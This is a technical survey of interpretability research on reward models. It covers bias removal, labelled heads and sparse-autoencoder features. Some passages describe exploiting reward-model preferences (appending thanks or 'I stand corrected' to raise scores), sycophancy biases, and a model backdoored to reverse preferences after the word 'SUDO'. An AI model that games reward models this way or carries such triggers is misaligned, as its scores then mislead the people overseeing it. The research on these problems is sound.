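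In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) generate pairs of short stretches of behaviour for a person to compare. Both stretches in a pair start from the same state, and each is shown with its average reward. They used a gridworld of a burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and can use a fire extinguisher. They learned the reward with AIRL from 1,000 expert games.

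One algorithm, Deviate and Continue, makes the agent depart from its original path three times and then lets the policy carry on. The other uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations at random and concentrates on the promising ones. Both choose the pair with the highest weighted score on six criteria:

- a large difference in reward
- similarity between the two paths
- variety relative to earlier explanations
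- a starting state where the choice of action matters
- realistic behaviour
- short paths

Wehner and colleagues measured how much could be learned from the explanations by training a neural network on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-written features such as the average distance to the nearest person. The network then predicted the rewards of unseen paths. Tree search produced the most informative examples, and random paths were the least informative. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, which accounts for only 36 per cent of the variance. Among the six criteria, weight on a large difference in reward was most strongly associated with learning. The researchers tested only one noisy reward in one environment, and they did not test human learners.

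Scoring by correlation removes the effects of scale and constant shifts, but not of shaping. Two short paths usually end in different states, so the potentials of those states affect the comparison. In the toy game, a one-move explanation with the designers' rewards would show 2 for leaving and 0 for taking the key. With potentials of 5 and 20, it would show −3 and 13, although the task is the same. Simplifying the reward first, or comparing only complete games, would reduce this problem.

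### From small environments to text

In a small gridworld, an analyst can list every transition, remove shaping exactly and find out whether two rewards favour the same policies. With language models, the equivalences are easier to handle, but covering all the transitions is much harder.

When a reward model scores only finished answers, there are no intermediate rewards for shaping to rearrange. Its training data still leaves one main thing undetermined, which is an amount added to every answer's score that depends only on the prompt. An analyst can remove this shift by subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt. This gives STARC's standard form for a task with a single decision, and is also the first step of GRPO's advantage calculation. Shaping matters again when a model scores each step of a solution, because a high score might mean that the step is good in itself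 or only that it brings the answer closer.

EPIC's standard form doesn't carry over to text, since it would require scoring impossible transitions, such as from half a poem to the middle of a tax return. Covering all answers uniformly is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, nearly all gibberish. Any test has to use a tiny selection, and a reward model whose scores match its designers' judgments on that selection could still contain a Mirage elsewhere. Text also has no ready equivalent of the hand-written features that described the burning building, so an analyst must first find out which attributes of an answer the score depends on.

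## Following the reward direction inside a language reward model

A language reward model computes its score $r$ from the answer's last hidden state $h$ as $r = w \cdot h + b$. The fixed vector $w$ is the reward direction, since only movement of $h$ along it changes the score.

The hidden state is itself a sum. At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running total, called the residual stream. This starts as the embedding $e$ of the token, and each layer adds two vectors to it. An attention block brings in information from other positions, and an MLP block processes the position on its own. If $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the two vectors that layer $\ell$ adds, the score of a model with $L$ layers is

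$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell\big) + b$$

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, used this sum to adapt several tools for studying text-generating models so that they work on reward models. One tool stops the sum after a chosen layer $\ell$. If $h_\ell$ is the running total at that point, then $w \cdot h_\ell + b$ is the score the model would give if the remaining layers added nothing. Computing this for a better and a worse answer gives the gap between their scores at each layer. Another tool, component attribution, computes each term of the sum separately. In practice, before applying $w$, the model also rescales the running total by a factor that depends on the whole total, so the terms are comparable within one answer but only roughly comparable between answers.

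Both tools observe an ordinary run of the model, whereas activation patching changes the run. The analyst runs the model on the better answer, replaces one component's output with the output that component gave on the worse answer, lets the later layers recompute, and records how much the score changes. This tests whether the high score depends on that component. Patching the component's output from the better answer into a run on the worse answer tests whether the component is enough to restore a high score.

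### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the hidden state has three coordinates, with $w = (2, 0, 1)$ and $b = -3$. Answer A is correct and answer B is wrong, and both start from the embedding $(1, 0, 0)$. Layer 1 detects correctness and records it in the second coordinate, adding $(0, 3, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1, 0)$ for B. Layer 2 copies the second coordinate into the first, adding $(3, 0, 0)$ for A and $(1, 0, 0)$ for B. Layer 3 adds $(0, 0, 4)$ to every answer. The final states are $(4, 3, 4)$ for A and $(2, 1, 4)$ for B, so the scores are 9 and 5.

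| Component | Contribution to A's score | Contribution to B's score | Change in A's score after patching in B's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Layer 2 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Layer 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gap between the answers is 0 after layer 1 and 4 after layer 2. Attribution assigns layer 1 a contribution of 0 because $w$ has zero weight on the second coordinate, where layer 1 writes. But patching layer 1 removes A's whole advantage, since layer 2 then copies the wrong value. Layer 3 adds 4 points to A's score, but patching it has no effect because it adds the same amount to B's. The patching effects add up to −8, twice the size of the gap, because layer 2 depends on layer 1 and patching either one removes the whole gap.

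### Where the preference appears

Nadaf tested the tools on two reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B outputs a single score, and ArmoRM combines 19 labelled scores with weights that depend on the prompt. ArmoRM has no single reward direction, so the library uses the average of its 19 directions. The test data for each model were about 695 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better.

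The table gives the depth at which the gap first reached half its final value, as a percentage of the way through the network. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across pairs.

| Type of pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 90 ± 13 | 73 ± 26 |
| Safety | 90 ± 11 | 78 ± 22 |
| Correctness | 91 ± 11 | 64 ± 34 |
| Verbosity | 93 ± 6 | 68 ± 24 |

Nadaf suggests that Skywork forms a single preference near its output, while ArmoRM's figures are earlier and more variable because it produces multiple scores. The toy example is a reason for caution, because layer 1 had already distinguished the two answers while the gap along $w$ was still zero. Skywork may likewise distinguish good answers from bad ones well before 90 per cent depth, but represent that difference along $w$ only around that depth.

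Attribution also points to the last layer, whose MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 helpfulness, safety and correctness pairs in both models.

### Attribution and patching disagree

Nadaf then took one pair from each of these three categories and patched each of the 64 attention and MLP blocks in turn. If attribution identified the components that matter, it would rank the blocks in a similar order to patching. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

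| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60 points, but the late MLPs had almost no patching effect. The largest patching effect, 30.31 points, came from the MLP in the first layer.

Both sets of numbers can be correct because attribution measures only what a component itself writes along $w$, while patching also measures the resulting changes in later layers. An early layer, like layer 1 in the example, may write almost nothing along $w$ and still have a large effect on the reward.

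Nadaf explains the late MLPs' results by redundancy, meaning that parallel paths compensate when one MLP changes. This can't apply to the last MLP, because only the rescaling comes after it. Patching it should change the score by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two answers. It can therefore have a large attribution and a tiny patching effect if it adds about the same amount to both, as layer 3 does in the example.

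The largest patching effects are also suspiciously large. Replacing one block's output moved Skywork's score by 30 points, almost five times the average difference of 6.4 points between the two answers in a helpfulness pair. The two answers have different words and lengths, so early activations from one don't fit the positions of the other. Part of the 30-point effect may come from a mixture of activations that never occurs in normal use.

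Nadaf acknowledges that the comparison uses single pairs. Patching every block takes about 30 minutes per pair, while attribution takes 10 seconds. Six comparisons are enough to show that attribution can be a very poor guide to causes, but they provide little information about the typical correlation. Attribution is still useful for choosing what to patch.

### Concept directions and their removal

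An analyst can also begin with an attribute, such as length or hedging, and ask whether it moves $h$ along $w$. The usual method is to collect final hidden states for texts with the attribute and texts without it, and subtract one average, $\mu_-$, from the other, $\mu_+$:

$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

If $w \cdot p$ is positive, moving a hidden state along the concept direction $p$ raises the score. The method requires the texts to differ only in the attribute, because $p$ will include anything else that differs on average.

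Nadaf's results for Skywork illustrate the problem. The cosine between $p$ and $w$ was 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. Confident and hedged writing are near opposites, so the two cosines should have opposite signs. Both sets of examples probably also differed in something else that the model rewards. Nadaf also added each of six concept directions to the residual stream, found that the score rose in a straight line, and took this as strong evidence that the model represents the concepts linearly. But each slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the corresponding cosine. Any vector added just before a linear head would produce that pattern, so the test adds little information beyond the cosines.

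The analyst can remove a concept with the kind of projection that Hilton and colleagues used to delete the buzzsaw feature:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With $\alpha = 1$, nothing along $p$ remains. Since this happens just before the head, it has the same effect as changing the head once:

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - \alpha\,(w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

In the toy model, suppose that padding an answer moves its hidden state along $p = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot p = 2$, so each unit of padding adds 2 points to the score. Removing $p$ changes the head to $(0.8, 0, -0.6)$, and padding no longer affects the score. But the gap between the correct and the wrong answer also falls from 4 to 1.6, because correctness and padding both change the first coordinate. The more a bias overlaps with what makes answers good, the more removing it shrinks the gap between good and bad answers.

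### Which biases can be removed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied this method to five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-V2 family, one comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa.

The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct solution of similar length (171 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). The table shows how often each model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

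| Reward model | Short correct solution | Padded correct solution | Short, after removal | Padded, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias towards long answers. It can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of equal length, so its 83.7 per cent reflects padding alone. The other four models have the opposite bias and often prefer a wrong solution to a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to prevent a preference for length. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in every model. It hardly affected accuracy on short solutions, except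 in DeBERTa, where that accuracy was already at chance.

The reversed bias applies to padded mathematics but not to all text. On RewardBench2, a broader benchmark, all five models still tended to give longer answers higher scores. Some of that may be justified, since longer answers can be better.

Hedging lowered accuracy more. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After removal, the drop was no more than 1.8 points for any model. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the blunt version 0.7 per cent of the time before removal and 60.2 per cent afterwards. After removal, the models still mostly preferred the direct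 version of a correct answer when they had ranked the options correctly, and were much less likely to do so when they had not.

A related test measured how well the models' preferences for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence matched how often they were right. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its original correlation. So the same concept can be mostly bias in one reward model and partly useful information in another, and the analyst needs labelled answers to tell which.

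All five models also favoured some positions in a list of options. DeBERTa preferred the last option and the others tended to prefer the first. When the correct multiple-choice answer moved between positions A and D in the mathematics test, DeBERTa's accuracy had a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Removal reduced this to 4.3 points, but left the standard deviation for Skywork-Llama-8B almost unchanged, at 7.6 points before and 7.7 after.

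Sycophancy was much harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. The concept direction separates agreement with the user from disagreement, but agreement is correct when the user is right. On general reasoning tasks, removing the direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. It also reduced the benefit of a correct suggestion from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent on questions that the model otherwise got wrong. In the AllenAI model, removing the direction increased agreement with wrong suggestions on mathematics.

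The last bias concerns writing style. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how likely each answer was under that model relative to the other nine, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models tended to score answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct higher, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of that model may also be better on average, so this doesn't prove a bias towards the style itself.

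To check whether each bias occupies one direction, they trained a linear classifier to detect it in the hidden states, removed the classifier's direction, and trained another. For length in the AllenAI model, the first classifier ranked a random padded solution above a random short one 99.6 per cent of the time, and the second did so 50.9 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing. In the smallest Skywork model, the second classifier still reached 77.0 per cent, so length must occupy several directions there. The first classifier could detect style, but one direction didn't capture it. In every model, agreement with wrong suggestions was hard to separate from agreement with correct ones, which explains why removing sycophancy also removed deference to users who were right.

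Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues describe this as no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread between the five best models on the leaderboard. The AllenAI model lost 1.9 points. These losses are still small for a method that repairs a known bias without retraining.

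### Choosing which edits to make

Fein and colleagues decided in advance which bias to remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, select edits separately for each dataset. They train a sparse encoder to assign one number to each of several attributes, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They then find the direction $C_a$ in which hidden states vary with attribute $a$, and change only the head:

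$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C_a}{C_a \cdot C_a}\,C_a$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the edit is the projection derived above. For each attribute, the method uses the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. On a new dataset, it ranks attributes without preference labels, using how strongly the scores vary with each attribute and how much each edit would change the scores.

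Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. In Arena-StyleConflict, people preferred the answer with the less attractive style, so a model that penalised polished writing would also improve. The limit on lost accuracy partly guards against this. One model rose from 20.3 to 56.1 per cent on that set, so it was no longer misled by style but was only slightly better than chance. Liu and colleagues also report less verbosity and sycophancy in policies trained on an edited model.

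Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons throughout the network instead of the head. Their method, CIRM, identifies neurons whose activations correlate with any of five surface features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. It then fixes those activations at their median values, so they are the same for every answer. Most of these neurons were in early layers.

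CIRM's direct effects were small. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent in one reward model and fell from 49.8 to 49.0 in another. CIRM fixed about 21,000 neurons in the first model and only 1,900 in the second, which may explain the difference. Subtracting points for length raised accuracy on the hard part to 51.3 and 59.6 per cent, but lowered it by 2.7 and 6.0 points where the better answer had the richer style. CIRM changed accuracy there by only about half a point. Shinoda and colleagues found clearer benefits in policies trained on the edited models' judgements.

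### Reward models with labelled heads

Another approach is to build a reward model whose parts have names from the start. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM by freezing an existing reward model and replacing its single head with 19. Each head is a linear probe, $r_i = w_i \cdot h$, fitted to one column of ratings in a public dataset. Five heads predict people's ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in the HelpSteer dataset. Others predict GPT-4's ratings of honesty and truthfulness, labels for whether an answer was safe, and ratings of code.

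A small network called the gate reads the prompt and gives each head a weight $g_i(x)$. These weights are never negative and add up to 1. Since most of the heads turned out to favour long answers, the final score corrects for the verbosity head:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected head had no rank correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. They then trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the model it was built from. Because of the correction, verbosity usually lowers an answer's score, whereas it raises the score along the average direction in Nadaf's analysis. Nadaf's figures for ArmoRM therefore describe only an approximation of its actual score.

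Because the final step is a weighted sum, anyone can see exactly how many points each head contributed. A head's label tells readers which ratings it learned to predict, but the head may not measure the named quality on other kinds of text, and the gate may not use it for that purpose. The model's documentation, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model (ArmoRM)*, gives an example in which the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The "code-complexity" head had the largest weight, 0.199, followed by verbosity at −0.109. The gate learned only to rank answers correctly, so it can use the code head for whatever that head happens to track in ordinary prose.

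An informal independent audit measured how often each of the 19 heads scored the preferred answer above the rejected one, and passed those that did so at least 65 per cent of the time. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic released. Seventeen passed on RewardBench, and the audit reported that 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a successor to HelpSteer.

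These totals deserve little weight. On hh-rlhf, several of the failed heads were clearly better than chance, and on HelpSteer2 the audit passed some that scored below 65 per cent. The audit also named heads "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which is among ArmoRM's 19 labels. At least four outputs therefore had the wrong name, and the results reported for "safety" could belong to a different head. The five HelpSteer names match real labels, so their results are more informative. The last column uses pairs that differ by at least two points on the named rating and at most one point on each of the other four, on scales from 0 to 4.

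| Head | hh-rlhf | HelpSteer2, ordinary pairs | HelpSteer2, pairs chosen to isolate the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 63.7% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 60.5% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 57.8% | 95.0% |

The heads could be accurate despite their low figures for hh-rlhf. In part of that collection, people chose the less harmful answer, which may be a short refusal. Accurate helpfulness and verbosity heads would both score such a refusal lower, contradicting the human choice. Ordinary preference data can't test whether a head measures a quality, because they only show whether people want more of it.

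The isolated pairs are a much better test of the labels, although HelpSteer2 uses the same five scales as the data that trained these heads. The verbosity head passes easily, and the complexity head also does well, though it was tested on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness head is less convincing, because four other heads matched the human ratings more often than it did on pairs chosen to differ in helpfulness. Its scores also correlated at 0.94 with the correctness head's across 1,600 hh-rlhf answers, so a high helpfulness score may mean little more than that the answer looked correct.

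## Breaking a reward model into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder splits a reward model's activations into thousands of features without using labels. An analyst then works out what each feature responds to and whether it raises the score. This could reveal preferences that nobody had thought to test for. ArmoRM's 19 heads, by contrast, are named for qualities that people and GPT-4 had already rated, and concept directions require an analyst to think of an attribute first.

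### Training the autoencoder

The autoencoder is a small additional network. Its encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

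The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second favours using few features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The reward model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the hidden state is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has three features, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Three units of the first plus four of the second rebuild the state exactly, and so do five units of the third. The penalties are $7\lambda$ and $5\lambda$, so training favours using the third feature alone. If the reward direction is $(2, -1)$, the score is 2. The first two features would contribute 6 and $-4$ to that score, while the third would contribute all 2 points by itself. Both breakdowns sum to the correct score, so a feature's contribution depends on the dictionary as well as on the reward model.

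A common variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the $k$ strongest features. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a dictionary 16 times as large as the hidden state. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which 192 are active for any one text. In tests on a smaller model, they varied the dictionary size from 8 to 32 times the hidden state and $k$ from 48 to 240. Benchmark scores stayed between 62.0 and 63.9, so accuracy is little help in choosing between dictionaries.

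### Naming a feature and measuring its effect

To name a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard check of the resulting description. A second model is given the description and 100 other texts, half of which activate the feature, and guesses which ones do. Its accuracy measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active, but not what the feature does to the score.

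If the autoencoder reads the last hidden state, that effect is simple to compute. Feature $j$ contributes $z_j\,(w \cdot d_j)$ points, where $w$ is the reward direction. The autoencoder's error contributes a further $w \cdot (h - \hat h)$, which belongs to no feature. At an earlier layer, the analyst has to subtract $z_j d_j$ from the hidden state, run the remaining layers and see how much the score changes. Repeating this for every feature is expensive, so a gradient gives a first estimate:

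$$\Delta r_j \approx -\,z_j\, d_j \cdot \nabla_h r$$

The analyst then ablates only the features with the largest estimates.

### Answers written to suit the features

The first public experiment of this kind on a language reward model was informal and took place in 2024. The experimenters took an open preference model with about 7 billion parameters and trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features on each of six layers. They selected the 2,000 pairs from hh-rlhf with the largest differences in score, used gradients to pick 300 features, and ablated them one at a time.

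The model penalised "I don't know", repeated text and web addresses. It rewarded thanks, replies such as "No problem!", and admissions of error. Removing the "I don't know" feature from one answer raised its score from 4.79 to 6.02. The experimenters then wrote answers to exploit these patterns. On several factual questions, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling the user "you're right" and "I stand corrected". In another test, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than an irrelevant sentence about Paris.

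These edits showed that the features pointed to real preferences but explained only part of the effect. Ablating five web-address features together didn't raise the score of answers with made-up links to that of an irrelevant fact. Ablating the four thanks features returned the score to that of the plain answer in only two of the versions tested. The experimenters also failed to exploit some features, including those active on film titles and famous people's names.

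The preference model was weak, and the test answers were short and often unlike anything a chatbot would write. One commenter suggested that the model might rely on better cues with more typical text. Another asked whether it would work as well to read high-scoring answers, guess what they shared and edit an answer to check, since developers had already discovered the bias towards length that way. One of the experimenters replied that features can expose accidental changes. For example, someone who shortens an answer might also remove its final full stop, which affects the score too. Features could plausibly help in designing controlled comparisons for this reason, but the experiment didn't compare the two methods.

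### Building the score out of features

Zhang and colleagues avoid the unexplained remainder by making the features the only route to the score. Their system, SARM, starts with an autoencoder trained on the middle layer of an ordinary language model, using only the last token of each sentence. They discard all the layers above it, attach the encoder, and give each feature one weight:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

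They then train the weights and the lower layers on 80,000 preference pairs. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features help. But the random version still beat ArmoRM's 66.5, so a good score is weak evidence that the features are meaningful.

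The sum is exact, but the feature labels are less certain. GPT-4o labeled one positively weighted feature "ethical considerations", but its examples include both a warning about sensitive information and a routine offer to answer more questions. The examples for a "derogatory and offensive" feature include a mild joke set in a bar. A sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". The training method may contribute to these mismatches because the encoder is frozen while the layers below it change, so a feature that once responded to one concept may later respond to several.

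As a causal test, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. Scores for preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. The formula guarantees that the edit changes only the scores of answers that activate the feature, so the test mainly shows which answers those are. The result supports the feature's safety label, but the comparison group combined rejected answers to safety prompts with all answers to other prompts, which could hide a change in the rejected answers' scores.

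In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) build a much smaller preference model from autoencoders that others had trained on Gemma and Llama language models. They choose the 128 features whose activation most favours preferred answers and the 128 that most favour rejected ones, project the hidden state onto those 256 directions, and train a small network to convert the projections into a score. The table shows how often different inputs to that network led to the right choice between two answers for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

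| Input | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strengths of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Random directions do nearly as well as the selected ones, and the whole hidden state does at least as well. Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions generalise better, because policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher when trained on data filtered by SparseRM than on data filtered using the whole hidden state. These gains are weak evidence, since an accuracy near 80 per cent on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points. SparseRM is also harder to interpret than SARM, because its 256 projections are not sparse and its network mixes them in a hidden layer,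 so a feature has no fixed effect on the score. SparseRM's main advantage is that it trains less than 1 per cent as many parameters as a conventional reward model.

### Finding the pairs that teach safety

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use features to examine the training data. They trained small reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature $i$, they added up its activations at sentence ends over all chosen answers, $h_i^+$, and all rejected answers, $h_i^-$, and computed

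$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$, the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If $h_i^+ = 300$, $h_i^- = 100$ and $C = 100$, then $s_i = 0.4$. GPT-4o rated the safety relevance of the features with the largest positive or negative scores, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating. GPT-4o's rating was identical to a human's for more than 80 per cent of 500 randomly chosen features.

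They used these 32 features to rank the training pairs by how strongly each pair favours safe behaviour. They then reversed the labels of the top-ranked pairs, trained new reward models, and compared the results with those from other ways of choosing pairs. These are the RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model with 5 per cent of the labels reversed.

| How the pairs were chosen | Safety | Ordinary chat |
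|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest gap in reward | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| SAFER's features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

SAFER lowered the safety score the most and did not lower the chat score, which is good evidence that its features identify the pairs from which the model learns safety. The same ranking can also be used to clean a dataset. Removing the lowest-ranked 4 per cent of pairs raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and from 94.9 to 96.5 in a 3-billion-parameter model. These gains are small, given that removing random pairs could also move the score by about a point.

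This experiment doesn't establish that the original reward model computes its score from those features, because each result comes from a new model trained on different labels. Shi and colleagues tested that directly for one feature, which responds to refusals and appeals for peace. When they multiplied its activation by five, the scores of chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 points in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 points in 20 chat pairs. Applying the same change to unrelated features would show whether this effect is unusual.

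An accurate description of a feature can also mislead readers about what the model prefers. One SAFER feature responds to text about avoiding harm and respecting others, yet it is more active in rejected answers. In one example, the rejected answer is a refusal to explain how to perform a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*.

### Features on unfamiliar text

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests whether features carry over to new data. The researchers took pairs of answers that reward models ranked correctly and made changes that should not affect the better answer's lead. They either had GPT-4o reword both answers or added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. When a change reversed the ranking, they trained a classifier to distinguish the altered pair from ordinary pairs. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for a Skywork model with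 8 billion parameters, including on kinds of change it was not trained on.

| Change to the answers | Sparse features | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording by GPT-4o, as in training | 94.6% | 50.9% |
| Rewording by Claude | 72.5% | 53.5% |
| Added phrases, as in training | 93.9% | 68.9% |
| New added phrases | 83.1% | 54.9% |

The features carry over, but with a considerable loss. The comparison with raw activations may also exaggerate their value. Both methods average over the words of an answer, but the encoder sets weak signals to zero at each word before averaging, so a strong response to a single word is less likely to be lost. An encoder with random weights would do this too, so it would be a fairer baseline.

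Suppressing the 200 features that the changes activated most gave mixed results. In a model that other researchers had trained to reverse its preferences after the word "SUDO", it corrected 95.1 per cent of reversed rankings and preserved 95.6 per cent of ordinary ones. For rewording in the Skywork model, it corrected only 29.5 per cent of reversed rankings, preserved 85.8 per cent of ordinary ones, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score from 87.0 to 81.4. In another model, that score fell from 83.0 to 59.6. The method replaces the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors may cause some of the damage.

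### How well random features do

Korznikov and colleagues question sparse autoencoders more broadly. They tested four popular designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them the most common ones. TopK, the design used in SARM and SAFER, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder could therefore easily miss a rare but harmful preference, which is just what an auditor would want to find.

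They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding the feature directions close to random starting values. The descriptions of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal training. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.69 on detecting concepts, compared with 0.72 for normal training, and 0.73 on editing facts, compared with 0.72.

"Close to random" is a loose description, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn. Stricter versions did worse, and with a completely frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general. They didn't study reward models, but the comparisons with random components in SARM and SparseRM are similar checks. The learned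 features did better by 5.2 points in SARM and by 1.4 to 2.9 points in SparseRM.

Length can also confound a search for reward features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts, with median lengths of 1,211 and 453 words. A feature that is more active in the first group might respond to sound reasoning, or only to long and complete solutions. SAFER has a version of this problem because it adjusts for length when ranking pairs but not when choosing features.

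### Looking for the reward inside the trained policy

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to recover the reward indirectly, from a policy after training. They trained small language models to continue film reviews positively. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4, so the researchers knew the true reward. They compared each model's weights before and after training, chose the five MLP layers that had changed most, and trained sparse autoencoders on those layers.

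They then made sets of sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as a positive reward, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as a negative one. They trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the autoencoders' outputs, then compared its predictions with the word list.

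| Model | Rank correlation with true ratings | Positive words with correct sign | Negative words with correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
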